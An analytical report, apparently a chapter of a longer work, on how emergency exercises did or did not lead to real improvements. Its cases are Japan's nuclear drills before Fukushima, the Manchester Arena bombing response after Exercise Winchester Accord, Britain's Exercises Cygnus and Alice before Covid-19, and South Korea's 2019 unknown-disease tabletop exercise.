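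Japan also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where radioactive material would travel. The earthquake cut the link that supplied the plant data needed for full forecasts, but operators still used SPEEDI to predict the direction of spread by assuming a fixed rate of release. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, another chapter of the interim report, argues that local officials could probably have used these forecasts to choose safer routes. The off-site centre or NISA was supposed to publish the results, but the centre was unable to and NISA did not think to do so. Some residents fled to places with high radiation levels. A drill in which the off-site centre stopped working might have forced officials to decide who would take over the forecasts.

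### Why a realistic scenario was awkward

The most direct evidence of motive comes from a 2006 dispute over evacuation zones. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines for emergency planning, was considering an international proposal to evacuate everyone within about 5 kilometres of a reactor as soon as its core was damaged, if possible before any release of radioactive material. NISA objected that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan, and that the new zone would unsettle local people and make them think the existing measures were inadequate.

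Shizuyo Kusumi, a member of the commission, recalled NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, saying at a working lunch that May, "Don't wake a sleeping child." He argued that the public had finally calmed down after Tokaimura and saw no reason to start the discussion again. The commission did not consider the fear of alarming people a rational objection, but it still postponed the zone, partly because Japan had no equivalent of the American system for grading emergencies. In March 2011 the government brought Hirose back as an adviser, and he helped draw the evacuation areas.

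Hirose's remark is direct evidence of motive, but it is one person's recollection and concerns zones, not drills. There is also some direct evidence about the drills. The members of the working group told the Cabinet Secretariat's investigators that the scenario moved people before the release because residents would not have agreed to an evacuation that began afterwards.

The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that regulators were reluctant to make new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, and that TEPCO feared interruptions to its operations and a weaker position in lawsuits. The same concerns may plausibly have kept the drill scenarios mild, but this is an inference, and neither finding proves it. The government's investigators wrote that local emergency systems and evacuation plans existed "only for form's sake", which is a judgement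 on the plans and only indirectly on the drills. To explain why the drills left out an earthquake, the Cabinet Office said that it was short of staff, had given priority to single disasters, and could not decide which combination to plan for.

The evidence suggests how a drill can become a ritual without anyone falsifying a result. The organisers choose an accident that the existing plan can handle, the participants handle it, and residents take this as proof that they are safe. A harder scenario the next year would imply that the earlier reassurance was wrong, so every success makes an honest test more awkward. Because the participants succeed, no one gets the list of failures to correct that a crew's repeated failures would have provided.

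### Could any drill have prepared the staff?

The tsunami reached about 14 metres above sea level, and the plant's main buildings stood at 10 metres. Most seismologists had not expected an earthquake of that size there. The tsunami destroyed equipment, scattered debris across the site, and left workers without lighting as radiation rose. NAIIC concluded that staff so poorly trained and prepared could not have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power.

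Better training might have changed some of what happened at Fukushima. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that turns steam from the reactor back into water. When the power failed, its valves probably closed automatically, but the staff believed for hours that it was working. Nobody at the plant had long experience of running one, and the Cabinet Secretariat's interim report calls the training perfunctory. The mistake delayed the use of fire engines to pump water into the reactor. Plant managers told staff to prepare to do this at about 17:00 on 11 March, but pumping didn't begin until around 04:00 the next morning.

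Even so, Unit 1 is weak evidence that drills would have saved the plant. TEPCO later calculated that damage to the unit's core began at about 18:50 on the first evening, so even a well-drilled crew would have had little time.

The operators of Unit 3 had much longer to act. They switched off its emergency cooling pump at 2:42 on 13 March, before they had another way to get water into the reactor, and did not promptly tell the plant's managers. Water did not flow again until 9:25, although fire engines had been available since the previous morning. TEPCO calculated that core damage began at about 10:40, some 43 hours after the tsunami. At Unit 2, the plant's manager ordered preparations for pumping in water before the cooling system stopped. The government's investigators thought faster action might have reduced the damage and the release of radioactive material, but they would not say it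 could have prevented the explosions.

The organisers could have run a useful drill without predicting the tsunami. They could have simulated a power loss from any cause and asked the staff how they would cool the reactors the next day. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total blackout. Most of the failures at the off-site centre, such as the short maps and the missing filters, had nothing to do with the height of the wave.

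### How Japan designs and grades drills now

Drill scenarios changed quickly after the Fukushima accident. In March 2012, a drill near the Tsuruga plant began with an earthquake that cut off outside power, according to The Japan Times' *Thousands drill for nuke plant disasters in Fukui* (2012). About 3,500 people took part, though the simulated evacuation order covered only about 400 residents. The first national drill after the accident, in October 2013, tested guidelines that had widened the evacuation radius to 30 kilometres. The Japan Times' *Nuclear disaster drill aims for more realism* (2013) contrasted it with the government's "usual scripted rehearsals".

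The government now plans for natural and nuclear disasters together. The Cabinet Office's *2025 Disaster Management White Paper* (2025) describes how the two national headquarters for these emergencies share information and make decisions jointly. Regional planners are also supposed to use each drill to find and correct weaknesses in their evacuation plans, according to the Cabinet Office.

The law requires plant operators to report their drills to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, and to publish a summary. One such summary, the Nuclear Material Control Center's *防災訓練実施結果の原子力規制委員会への報告について* (2025), describes a two-part format that the regulator set out in August 2021. Staff first respond to a realistic scenario, then practise the legally required notifications separately. Presumably this lets a small site practise the notifications without inventing an implausibly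 severe accident. In a later drill, the Center worked on problems from its 2021 to 2023 exercises, using a scenario that included a simultaneous accident at a neighbouring University of Tokyo facility.

Fuel companies' reports from May 2026 follow a similar pattern. Nippon Nuclear Fuel Development's *防災訓練実施結果報告書* (2026) describes a drill on 2 December 2025 in which a simulated earthquake damaged a fuel assembly and radioactive gas escaped. Staff practised inspecting the site, answering the press and dealing with simultaneous accidents. However, the scenario took place during working hours on a weekday, when most of the people needed would already be there. Both this report and Nuclear Fuel Industries' *防災訓練実施結果報告書* (2026) use a standard form with a space for improvements to be made. Far more can go wrong at a power station than at these small sites.

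Ehime Prefecture, which hosts the Ikata nuclear plant, has outside assessors list what went well in its nuclear drills and what to reconsider. Ehime Prefecture's *専門機関による外部評価概要* records that, after the fiscal 2024 drill, they recommended agreeing in advance on a format for passing radiation readings to the prefecture's emergency headquarters. The assessors were independent of the prefecture but not of the industry, since they came from Hitachi Power Solutions, part of a group that builds reactors. Before the next year's results came in, the prefecture had set rules for sharing the readings and practised them in a tabletop exercise. Ehime Prefecture's *令和７年度原子力防災訓練における前年度課題への対応状況* lists this change beside the original criticism, along with responses to other problems from the year before.

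Ehime Prefecture's *令和７年度原子力防災訓練の検証結果（概要）* lists new criticisms of the drill held from 28 to 30 November 2025. Headquarters staff passed information on handwritten slips, which took too much work. Evacuees faced some confusion when many vehicles arrived at a reception point at once, and the town of Ikata ran its headquarters with unrealistically few people.

These drills test cooperation much more than the old ones did. A follow-up inquiry ten years after the accident (International House of Japan, 2026) found that the drills had improved cooperation among emergency responders. But it also raised the "ultimate question" of what the state and its emergency services will do if the plant's operator cannot handle a severe accident alone.

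## Exercise Winchester Accord and the Manchester Arena bombing

In May 2016, the emergency services of Greater Manchester held Exercise Winchester Accord, which simulated a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Unlike Japan's drills, it was hard enough to make the plans fail. The police officer in charge of the first response could not keep up with the work.

A year later, on 22 May 2017, Salman Abedi set off a bomb in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena, as people were leaving an Ariana Grande concert. He killed 22 people and, by a later police estimate, physically injured 237. The public inquiry, chaired by Sir John Saunders, concluded in the second volume of its report, on the emergency response, that the officer holding the same post that night had also had too much to do (Manchester Arena Inquiry, 2022).

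### The Force Duty Officer and Operation Plato

The Force Duty Officer is the police inspector who commands a force's response from its control room until more senior officers take over. In Greater Manchester this officer could also declare Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to a marauding attack, in which armed terrorists move from place to place killing people.

Under Plato, the police divide the area into hot, warm and cold zones. Only suitably trained firearms officers may enter a hot zone, while specialist paramedics can work in a warm one. The zones protect rescuers from any terrorist still at large, but the police have to set them, tell the fire and ambulance services where they are, and revise them as the danger changes. In the first minutes, the Force Duty Officer had to do much of this while also directing armed police.

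The three services also had a shared doctrine, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles. Under it, their commanders should meet in one place and, until they can, keep talking to each other.

### What went wrong at the Trafford Centre

The exercise simulated an attack similar to the one in November 2015, when suicide bombers and gunmen attacked Paris. Michael Lawlor, a fire station manager, told the inquiry that the fire and ambulance services had both expected a call from the Force Duty Officer or a firearms commander, according to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*. The police did not call them forward. Press accounts differ on the length of the delay, but Counter-IED Report's *Manchester Arena inquiry* puts it at more than two hours and says it would have cost lives in a real attack.

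Saunders found that the Force Duty Officer in the exercise had been overwhelmed, particularly in the early stages. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), he thought the force had missed a significant opportunity to plan for a similar attack. The specific problem was that one person had too many tasks while two other services waited for that person to call. The police could have given the officer more help, and all three services could have found a way to make contact that didn't depend on the call.

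In July 2016 another exercise, Sherman, simulated an attack in the City Room, where the bombing later happened. The Independent reported that Paul Greaney, the inquiry's lead lawyer, said all the problems from these exercises appeared in some form on the night of the bombing. An overloaded control-room officer would have been a weakness wherever the attack took place.

The inquiry also heard that the police "left after doing their bit" in joint exercises, according to Ebrahimi in *Police 'failed to co-operate' in training before Manchester Arena attack*. If so, the services had little chance to practise the later stages of a rescue together.

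### A warning given aloud

In November 2016, the police inspectorate visited Greater Manchester as part of a national review of how ready forces were for a marauding attack. Ng (2021), in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*, reported evidence from Andrew Buchan, one of the inspectors, that the force relied too heavily on the Force Duty Officer, who had so many tasks that some might not get done. The inspectors found that the officer needed "more immediate support or resources". The force had acknowledged that the pressure would bring challenges but had not resolved the matter.

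The inspectors also questioned groups of staff. None of the unarmed officers they asked knew of the force's plans for responding to a terrorist attack or how to find them. Duty inspectors said they felt ill-prepared, and one said specific training could save lives.

Buchan gave the findings to an assistant chief constable, Cath Hankinson, in a hot debrief and told her that the officer's workload needed urgent attention. He agreed in evidence that the meeting had lasted no more than an hour, that he had taken no notes, and that he had sent the force nothing in writing afterwards. The inspectorate recorded the weakness in its own report, so it was a lesson observed by the usual definition. But the force had no letter that it had to answer and no deadline for fixing the problem.

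A letter might have helped, but the force could have acted without one, because the officer worked in its own control room and its leaders had the authority to add staff. In New Orleans, by contrast, responsibility for the buses passed between three levels of government. Saunders found that Greater Manchester Police had "longstanding corporate knowledge" of the risk. When the inquiry published its findings, the chief constable, Stephen Watson, admitted that the force had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises and apologised unreservedly. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* prints his statement.

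The inquiry heard that cuts in public funding had fallen especially hard on big-city forces such as Greater Manchester's, which partly excuses the force for not adding staff. But the cuts do not explain why, by the night of the bombing, the force had three different Plato plans and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one to follow. Saunders called the situation dangerous, whether or not it led to any deaths that night.

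### The night of 22 May 2017

Most of the times below come from the Manchester Arena Inquiry's chronology.

- **22:31.** The bomb explodes, and the police receive their first emergency call.
- **22:34.** Inspector Dale Sexton, the Force Duty Officer, learns of the attack. He immediately becomes both tactical and strategic commander.
- **22:40.** Sexton takes on two more roles, as initial tactical commander and strategic commander of the armed officers. A fire service liaison officer, Andrew Berry, tells crews to gather at Philips Park Fire Station, three miles from the Arena.
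- **22:43.** Two armed officers make a quick check of the City Room.
- **22:47.** Sexton declares Operation Plato after mistaken reports of gunfire. He does not tell the fire or ambulance service.
- **22:53.** Patrick Ennis, the first paramedic, enters the City Room.
- **22:57.** Sexton is struggling to manage his different roles, and callers find it hard to reach him by phone.
- **23:15.** Two more paramedics enter. They and Ennis are the only ones who go in to treat people there.
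- **23:39.** Rescuers bring the last living casualty out of the City Room.
- **23:58.** Police control-room staff try a radio channel proposed for all the services' control rooms. The fire control room answers.
- **00:37.** The first firefighters reach the scene, two hours and six minutes after the explosion, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021).

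Within six minutes of hearing about the bomb, Sexton held four command roles. Meanwhile, the emergency services chose different meeting places. British Transport Police, which covers the railway station beside the Arena, named a car park. The ambulance service sent crews to Manchester Central Fire Station while the fire engine based there was on its way to Philips Park.

The information they needed was available in the City Room. Armed officers had quickly established that the room held no gunmen and had posted guards at its entrances. Inspector Michael Smith, who commanded the police at the scene, and Ennis both thought it safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Saunders found that nobody from any of the services had asked Smith for his opinion.

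More senior officers could also have noticed what Sexton had not done. Almost all the senior commanders who gave evidence said it was not their job to check whether subordinates had done what they should. Saunders understood why, since checking takes time and can look like distrust, but he thought that if each commander had checked on arrival, they would have corrected serious omissions quickly.

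### Sexton's account

Sexton, now retired, told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the Plato declaration from the other services. Under the rules, the area would have become a hot zone, and rescuers would have had to leave the injured untreated while police dealt with any gunman (Townsend, 2021, *Arena Inquiry hears police officer did not tell emergency crews...*). Sexton feared that the other services would not send their people into the City Room.

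The fear was not unreasonable. Saunders found that some commanders were willing to risk their own safety but reluctant to risk the lives of people under their orders. He later recommended that the services send specialist crews forward unless there was good evidence against it.

The inquiry's chairman did not accept Sexton's explanation. He found that Sexton had overlooked the call because he "simply had too much to do." By 22:57 Sexton was struggling with his roles and hard to reach. The inquiry had also listened to recordings of messages sent to him reporting deaths, mass casualties and gunshots. Wilson (2021), in *Police duty officer tells Arena attack inquiry he went against guidelines*, called him "swamped".

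Other evidence also fits the chairman's finding better than Sexton's explanation. His reason for keeping Plato secret does not explain why he also failed to declare a major incident. Other police commanders did not notice that he hadn't, and the force did not declare one until nearly one in the morning.

The force's leaders also seem to have been unaware of any deliberate decision not to inform the other services. The mayor, Andy Burnham, had asked Lord Kerslake to review the response, and the then chief constable wrongly told him that the force could show that Sexton had informed the other services. Saunders accepted that the chief constable was repeating what others had told him, but more than nine months after the attack the force's leaders still had not discovered one of the most important facts about the response.

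The exercise finding matters even if Sexton's account is right, because the plan would then have left an inspector to choose alone, within minutes, between obeying a rule and getting help to the injured. The force could have found this problem in an exercise and resolved it beforehand with the fire and ambulance services.

### The inquiry's judgement on survival

Saunders concluded that John Atkinson, one of the 22 people who died, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. He found a remote possibility that a different rescue could have saved Saffie-Rose Roussos. The evidence was conclusive that none of the other 20 could have survived.

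Rescuers carried John Atkinson out of the City Room on a makeshift stretcher at 23:17, and his ambulance left for hospital at midnight. The inquiry's finding about him concerns the whole response, in which too few paramedics went in, no one brought the stretchers from the ambulances, and the firefighters, who are trained and equipped to move casualties, were absent. The Arena's medical provision was also inadequate. The inquiry did not find that more help for the Force Duty Officer would by itself have saved him.

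The delays also harmed people who lived. Lucy Jarvis, who had gone to the concert, waited two hours on the floor of the railway station. Surgeons then operated on her for 14 hours, and she spent eight weeks in hospital.

### What the services changed within weeks

According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's timeline of improvements, the services had a shared radio channel by the end of May 2017, within nine days of the bombing, and their control rooms tested it three times a day. In June they got a dedicated phone line to the Force Duty Officer. These changes came a year after firefighters and paramedics at the Trafford Centre exercise waited for a call that did not come, and six months after the inspectorate's warning.

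Neither change can have cost much relative to a police or fire budget, and neither needed new technology. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the lack of a shared channel for the control rooms among the twelve key failures of the response.

Some of the fixes did not require agreement with the police. In May 2017, the fire service had its control room's instructions changed so that a fire commander would automatically go to the scene. It could have done this after Winchester Accord, during which its crews were left waiting.

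A phone line lets other services call the Force Duty Officer, but it does not reduce the officer's workload, and an officer too busy to make a call may also be too busy to answer one. The inspectorate had asked for more support. By 2022, a fire service liaison officer sat with the Force Duty Officer during working hours, and the emergency phone line covered all other times, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*. Under the 2022 arrangements, the services would still have depended on the phone line and the radio channel at half past ten at night, when Abedi attacked.

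### More than 100 exercises

Greater Manchester Police had reportedly held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing, or about one a week. That number alone would not have proved that the force was ready, because it doesn't measure how many faults the force corrected between exercises. Another exercise would probably have shown again that the Force Duty Officer had too much to do.

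The exercises may well have helped in other ways. Armed officers reached the Arena quickly and in large numbers, and Saunders said the response had started well. The force had concentrated on this part of the job. The inspectorate had described the force's Plato plan as "very tactically focused" and short of detail on working with other agencies.

The exercises may also have left out people who needed the practice. Saunders recommended that the fire control room take part in exercises with the other services, and that the ambulance service include its non-specialist staff. On the night of the bombing, many of the non-specialists who responded knew little or nothing of the plans.

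At one stage he suggested abandoning the joint principles because they had failed at Manchester and in earlier emergencies. Every witness told him that they were still the best way to get help to the injured quickly, and he accepted this. He called for more practice "and the right sort of practice", and for changes whenever an exercise went wrong.

### What has happened to the recommendations

The inquiry found that the services' debriefs had been less effective than they could have been, and that the shortcomings they identified were not always corrected. Several of its 149 recommendations address this. It asked the Home Office and the department for local government to ensure that national and local systems record the lessons of every joint exercise and that changes follow. It also recommended that local resilience forums, the bodies in which emergency services and councils plan together,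 oversee debriefs after major exercises.

The inquiry also recommended that Force Duty Officers complete a full course on Operation Plato before taking the post, and that they not have to deal with the media during a major incident. It said Greater Manchester Police should have a single Plato plan and consult people who have served as Force Duty Officer when reviewing it. It also recommended that every police force set up a hotline to its Force Duty Officer. Greater Manchester Police had set one up over five years earlier, but hotlines had evidently not spread to every other force.

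Watson said in November 2022 that the force had already reorganised its control room on a single site, with more staff and better training, and that the new joint arrangements had proved effective in real major incidents since 2017. Performance in real incidents is better evidence than a revised plan, though this is the force's own assessment. Watson did not cite an exercise in which a Force Duty Officer had coped with the opening minutes of a marauding attack, which would be the most direct retest of the weakness found at the Trafford Centre.

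Saunders chose some of the recommendations to monitor, asked for written updates and witness statements, and held three days of hearings in June 2023. The Jersey Evening Post reported that police witnesses told him they had fulfilled recommendations to review the major incident plan and explain the other services' roles in it. Saunders said one of the most surprising things he had learned was that people at the scene had not noticed the fire service was missing.

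Those hearings were the last stage of the monitoring he had announced. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings*, the National Police Chiefs' Council coordinates and tracks national policing bodies' work on the volume's recommendations. Parliament has since passed the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, which places duties on venues but does not address the workload in a police control room. The 2023 evidence cannot show how many of the 149 recommendations were complete by 2026, or whether every force now has the hotline.

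## Exercise Cygnus, Covid-19 and a South Korean drill that was used

The inspectors who warned Greater Manchester Police sent the force nothing in writing, but Exercise Cygnus, the British government's influenza exercise of October 2016, produced a 57-page report with 22 numbered lessons. Ministers had a board set up to deal with the lessons, but 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020, three months after the first Covid-19 lockdown began.

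South Korea's disease control agency held a much smaller exercise on 17 December 2019. The agency's staff realised they needed a test for coronaviruses nobody had yet identified, and about three weeks later they used one on a patient.

### What Cygnus and Alice tested

Officials began planning Exercise Cygnus in 2014, postponed it to deal with Ebola, and held it over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the NHS, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (Pegg, 2020) describes the imaginary virus as a strain of H2N2 influenza that had emerged in Thailand. According to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), the exercise started in the seventh week of the pandemic. The virus would infect up to half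 the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

In its report, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, found the emergency command structures sound but judged the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The extracts that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published show why. The national strategy dated from 2011 and came with at least eight other documents, and no single plan explained which organisation did what. A participant from Essex complained of "too many plans" and wondered whether they contradicted each other. Public Health England's staff in the East Midlands had supported two local forums during the exercise, but in a real pandemic they would have had to support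 five.

If hospitals filled up, the NHS planned to use "reverse triage", moving patients into social care, including care homes. The most worrying finding was that local responders doubted social care could provide the support this would require. The report also found that participants had guessed how the public would react to measures such as mass burials, and had made some key decisions without considering the public's reaction.

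Cygnus could not test whether Britain was able to stop an outbreak. The UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* acknowledges that the exercise's designers did not set out to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. Hallett calls the narrow focus on influenza a fundamental flaw. The scenario was severe enough to strain Britain's plans, unlike the accident that Japan's nuclear planners had rehearsed, but it began so late in the outbreak that participants could only manage mass illness.

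Exercise Alice, held in London eight months earlier, came closer to what happened in 2020. It simulated an outbreak of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants wanted to know how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to isolate people in hotels, as the Koreans had done, or to ask them to stay at home.

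Alice ended with 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan for expanding its use, writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign these actions but didn't. Its top official, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. Nobody completed the briefing paper or the plan for quarantine.

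A briefing paper takes one official a few weeks to write. In September 2020, the department concluded in a review of its own performance that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood Asian countries' responses more fully.

### From the report to a standstill

In February 2017, Theresa May, then prime minister, chaired a meeting of the ministerial committee on threats and emergencies. Ministers agreed on a programme of work and asked officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, such as keeping non-essential workers at home. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the report's central conclusion, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The committee never met again, and by January 2020 it had in effect ceased to exist.

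The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, jointly chaired by officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department, took over the work in March 2017. Its plan covered hospitals, social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft law, but left out the radical measures and the question about non-essential workers.

The board was supposed to finish in early 2018. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning staff, warned that the health department had not committed enough people to the programme. A shortage of money had similarly stalled the follow-up to Hurricane Pam. In April 2018, two ministers wrote that much had been achieved but there was more to do, and promised another update in early 2019. The board met in November 2018 and not again until November 2019, when its members agreed that they needed to "re-invigorate" it. They next met on 23 January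 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading in China.

Officials later recorded the status of each lesson in a table dated 26 June 2020, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*. They counted eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as ongoing. Less than three weeks earlier, a health minister, Lord Bethell, had told the House of Lords that the government had "accepted and taken on board" all the recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. His statement did not strictly contradict the table, because a government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, but it would have misled anyone listening.

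The individual entries, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also published, show that the count of 14 is only a rough measure:

| Lesson | Status in June 2020 | What officials had done |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Hold regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers | Complete | The meetings were taking place because of Covid-19 |
| 6. Plan how health services would expand in a severe pandemic | Complete | Officials had written internal briefing papers, but the NHS was still drafting guidance for its staff in November 2019 |
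| 7. Develop the strategy for antiviral drugs | Ongoing | A stockpile and plans existed, and officials kept them under review |
| 8. Improve local delivery of antivirals | Ongoing | A proposal for choosing collection points was still under review |
| 9. Clarify planning for staff absence | Complete | A checklist for businesses existed, but officials had paused plans to send it out |

The pandemic itself had "completed" lesson 4. Lesson 7 might have stayed open forever, because drug stockpiles always need review. The government had probably learned fewer than eight lessons by the strict definition of a lesson learned.

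### Two lessons that stalled and one that did not

Long before Cygnus, Exercise Shipshape, held in 2003 after the SARS epidemic, had identified the need for a care homes strategy. The Welsh part of Cygnus went ahead in 2014, and its most significant finding was that the adult care sector might not cope. The same problem came up in the 2016 exercise, and the readiness board added social care to its plan.

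The work that followed was mostly on paper. NHS England and the health department wrote a briefing on social and community care for the chief medical officer, who approved it. They did not publish it, because they meant it as a basis for more detailed guidance later. Public Health England also updated its list of care providers that would receive protective equipment. But Hallett found that planning for extra capacity in health and social care was still incomplete in January 2020. Nobody had given the Cygnus report to private care home operators, so they could not learn from it.

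It would be unfair to expect a planning board to have fixed this alone. Social care in England was short of staff before the pandemic, and spare capacity costs money even in years without a pandemic. The board could have told ministers plainly how many extra places reverse triage required and what they would cost. Ministers would then have had to find the money or give up the plan.

The single plan for who does what, which officials called a "concept of operations", stalled partly because they decided to write it last, when all the other plans were ready to be fitted together. It also depended on all four nations agreeing a new version of the 2011 strategy, which they had not done. It was due to be the priority for the coming year when the government paused it to prepare for Brexit. The delay also affected Wales, where officials seem to have decided to do nothing until the British board had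 updated the strategy.

The work on new legislation went much better. Cygnus had shown that a severe pandemic would require temporary changes to the law. The Cabinet Office and the health department drafted a bill with the other three governments, and it became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Lawyers and civil servants could finish a draft without building or staffing anything. The board also completed some of its work on managing excess deaths.

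### Brexit and the other causes

Operation Yellowhammer was the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners stopped all other work except a few essential activities. Yellowhammer affected emergency planning in every part of the country. Scotland's equivalent of the readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer. In Northern Ireland, the health department paused its work on hospital and social care capacity and had not resumed it when Covid-19 arrived.

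Two ministers told the inquiry that the preparations for Brexit had also helped. Oliver Dowden, who was at the Cabinet Office at the time, said they had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. Michael Gove agreed. The inquiry also heard that the preparations had left the government with bigger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett acknowledges these benefits. But the extra staff still needed a plan that told them what to do, and the preparations for Brexit did not include building a system to test people for a virus and trace their contacts.

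Hallett concluded that the work would have been late with or without Yellowhammer, and the dates support her. The programme was already well behind when Brexit stopped it. Hammond had warned about the shortage of staff in August 2017, and the programme had missed its first deadline by April 2018. The surge in no-deal planning that she described to the board came in the months before November 2018.

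Brexit was not an unusual interruption. Roger Hargreaves, a later head of the government's crisis unit, told the inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. It is hard to blame emergency planning staff for dealing with a current flood before a pandemic that may be a decade away. But if the same small team handles both, it will keep postponing preparation. The board's chair seems to have foreseen this. At the November 2018 meeting, the board's last for a year, the chair reminded members that making one thing a priority should not mean neglecting the rest.

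Unclear accountability made it easy to neglect the work. The table lists "All" as the owner of lesson 3, on connecting national plans with local ones, which in practice is close to having no owner. Testing had a similar gap. Public Health England acknowledged in January 2017 that laboratories might not have enough capacity in a pandemic, and said it was unlikely to turn to private ones. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that the agency had refused to use private laboratories even though a huge expansion was obviously necessary. Duncan Selbie, who ran the agency, said mass testing had never been part of its plan. Both men may have been right, which would mean that nobody was responsible for mass testing.

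Hallett also blames rapid turnover among ministers and officials, which she says leaves no institutional memory. She gives less direct evidence for this than for the other causes, but Hancock's account is consistent with it. When he took office, officials told him about Cygnus and the readiness board, and he was reassured that there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The board stopped meeting four months later. A minister who had taken part in Cygnus might have asked what the board had finished.

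Secrecy is the least certain cause, and Hallett calls it only a possible one. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another group had gone to court in 2020. According to the campaigners' own website, Cygnus Reports, they made their first request in April of that year and the report was disclosed in October. The association did not hear of Exercise Alice until the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said councils would have planned differently if they had known quarantine might be needed. But the officials on the readiness board had read the Cygnus report and still fell behind, so publication would have helped mainly by letting outsiders press them.

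Hallett's broadest criticism is that the government had turned exercises into an end in themselves. Officials held them, wrote reports and set up groups, but the same problems with testing, tracing, isolation, borders and hospital capacity recurred between 2003 and 2016. This resembles a ritual drill, although the people who ran Cygnus tried to make it difficult and were frank about the result.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared for Covid-19 if it had acted on its past exercises. This is convincing for Alice and the exercises after SARS, which raised contact tracing and quarantine, but less so for Cygnus alone. If the government had completed all 22 lessons from Cygnus, it would have had clearer plans, more hospital and care capacity and a better idea of how people would behave. It would still have had no system for mass testing, because the lessons did not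 include one. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had compared Alice with Cygnus and asked how to stop a new disease from becoming a pandemic.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea responded poorly to a MERS outbreak in 2015, which infected 186 people and killed 38, according to *Understanding South Korea's Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*. Much of the spread took place inside hospitals. The public blamed the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC). The country then added beds for isolating patients and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought these changes were not enough. The government had not built specialist hospitals for infectious diseases, and the KCDC was still under the health ministry's control.

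In April 2018, the KCDC set up a task force of microbiologists, virologists and other experts to prepare for a disease with no known cause. They divided diseases by symptoms into five groups, such as respiratory illness and haemorrhagic fever, and worked out a sequence of tests for each. For a respiratory illness, the laboratory would check for 33 known microbes. If all the results were negative, the disease was probably new.

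The task force spent about three months preparing its exercise. *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by KCDC staff, describes what happened. The 22 participants included the head of the agency's infectious disease laboratories, the heads of the relevant departments, outbreak investigators and laboratory specialists. In the scenario, a Korean family of four came home from a tour of China and Hong Kong. The father and grandfather died of an unexplained illness, and a nurse and several of the father's friends and colleagues fell ill.

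The investigators in the scenario traced the patients' movements through interviews, security cameras, credit card records and satellite positioning data. The laboratory ruled out Ebola, influenza and many other infections, and grew the virus in cells. Genetic sequencing then showed that it closely resembled a known coronavirus. This identification took 12 days, and the participants concluded that they needed a quicker way to recognise an unfamiliar coronavirus.

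Laboratories usually detect a virus by looking for a piece of genetic code that belongs to it alone, so they need to know the code first. The KCDC solved this with a "pan-coronavirus" test, which copies two short stretches of a gene that coronaviruses have in common. If the test is positive, the laboratory reads the copied code to find out which coronavirus the patient has, or whether it is new.

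Officials in Wuhan announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, two weeks after the exercise. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, give the dates that followed:

- On 3 January the task force decided to test suspected cases in Korea. It added the pan-coronavirus test to its existing list.
- On 7 January it received samples from the first suspected patient. All the tests were negative, and she recovered.
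- On 19 January it received samples from a woman who had arrived at Incheon airport from Wuhan. The pan-coronavirus test was positive, and the code matched the genome that China had released a week earlier. The next day she became South Korea's first confirmed case.
- By 24 January all 18 regional public laboratories were using the test.
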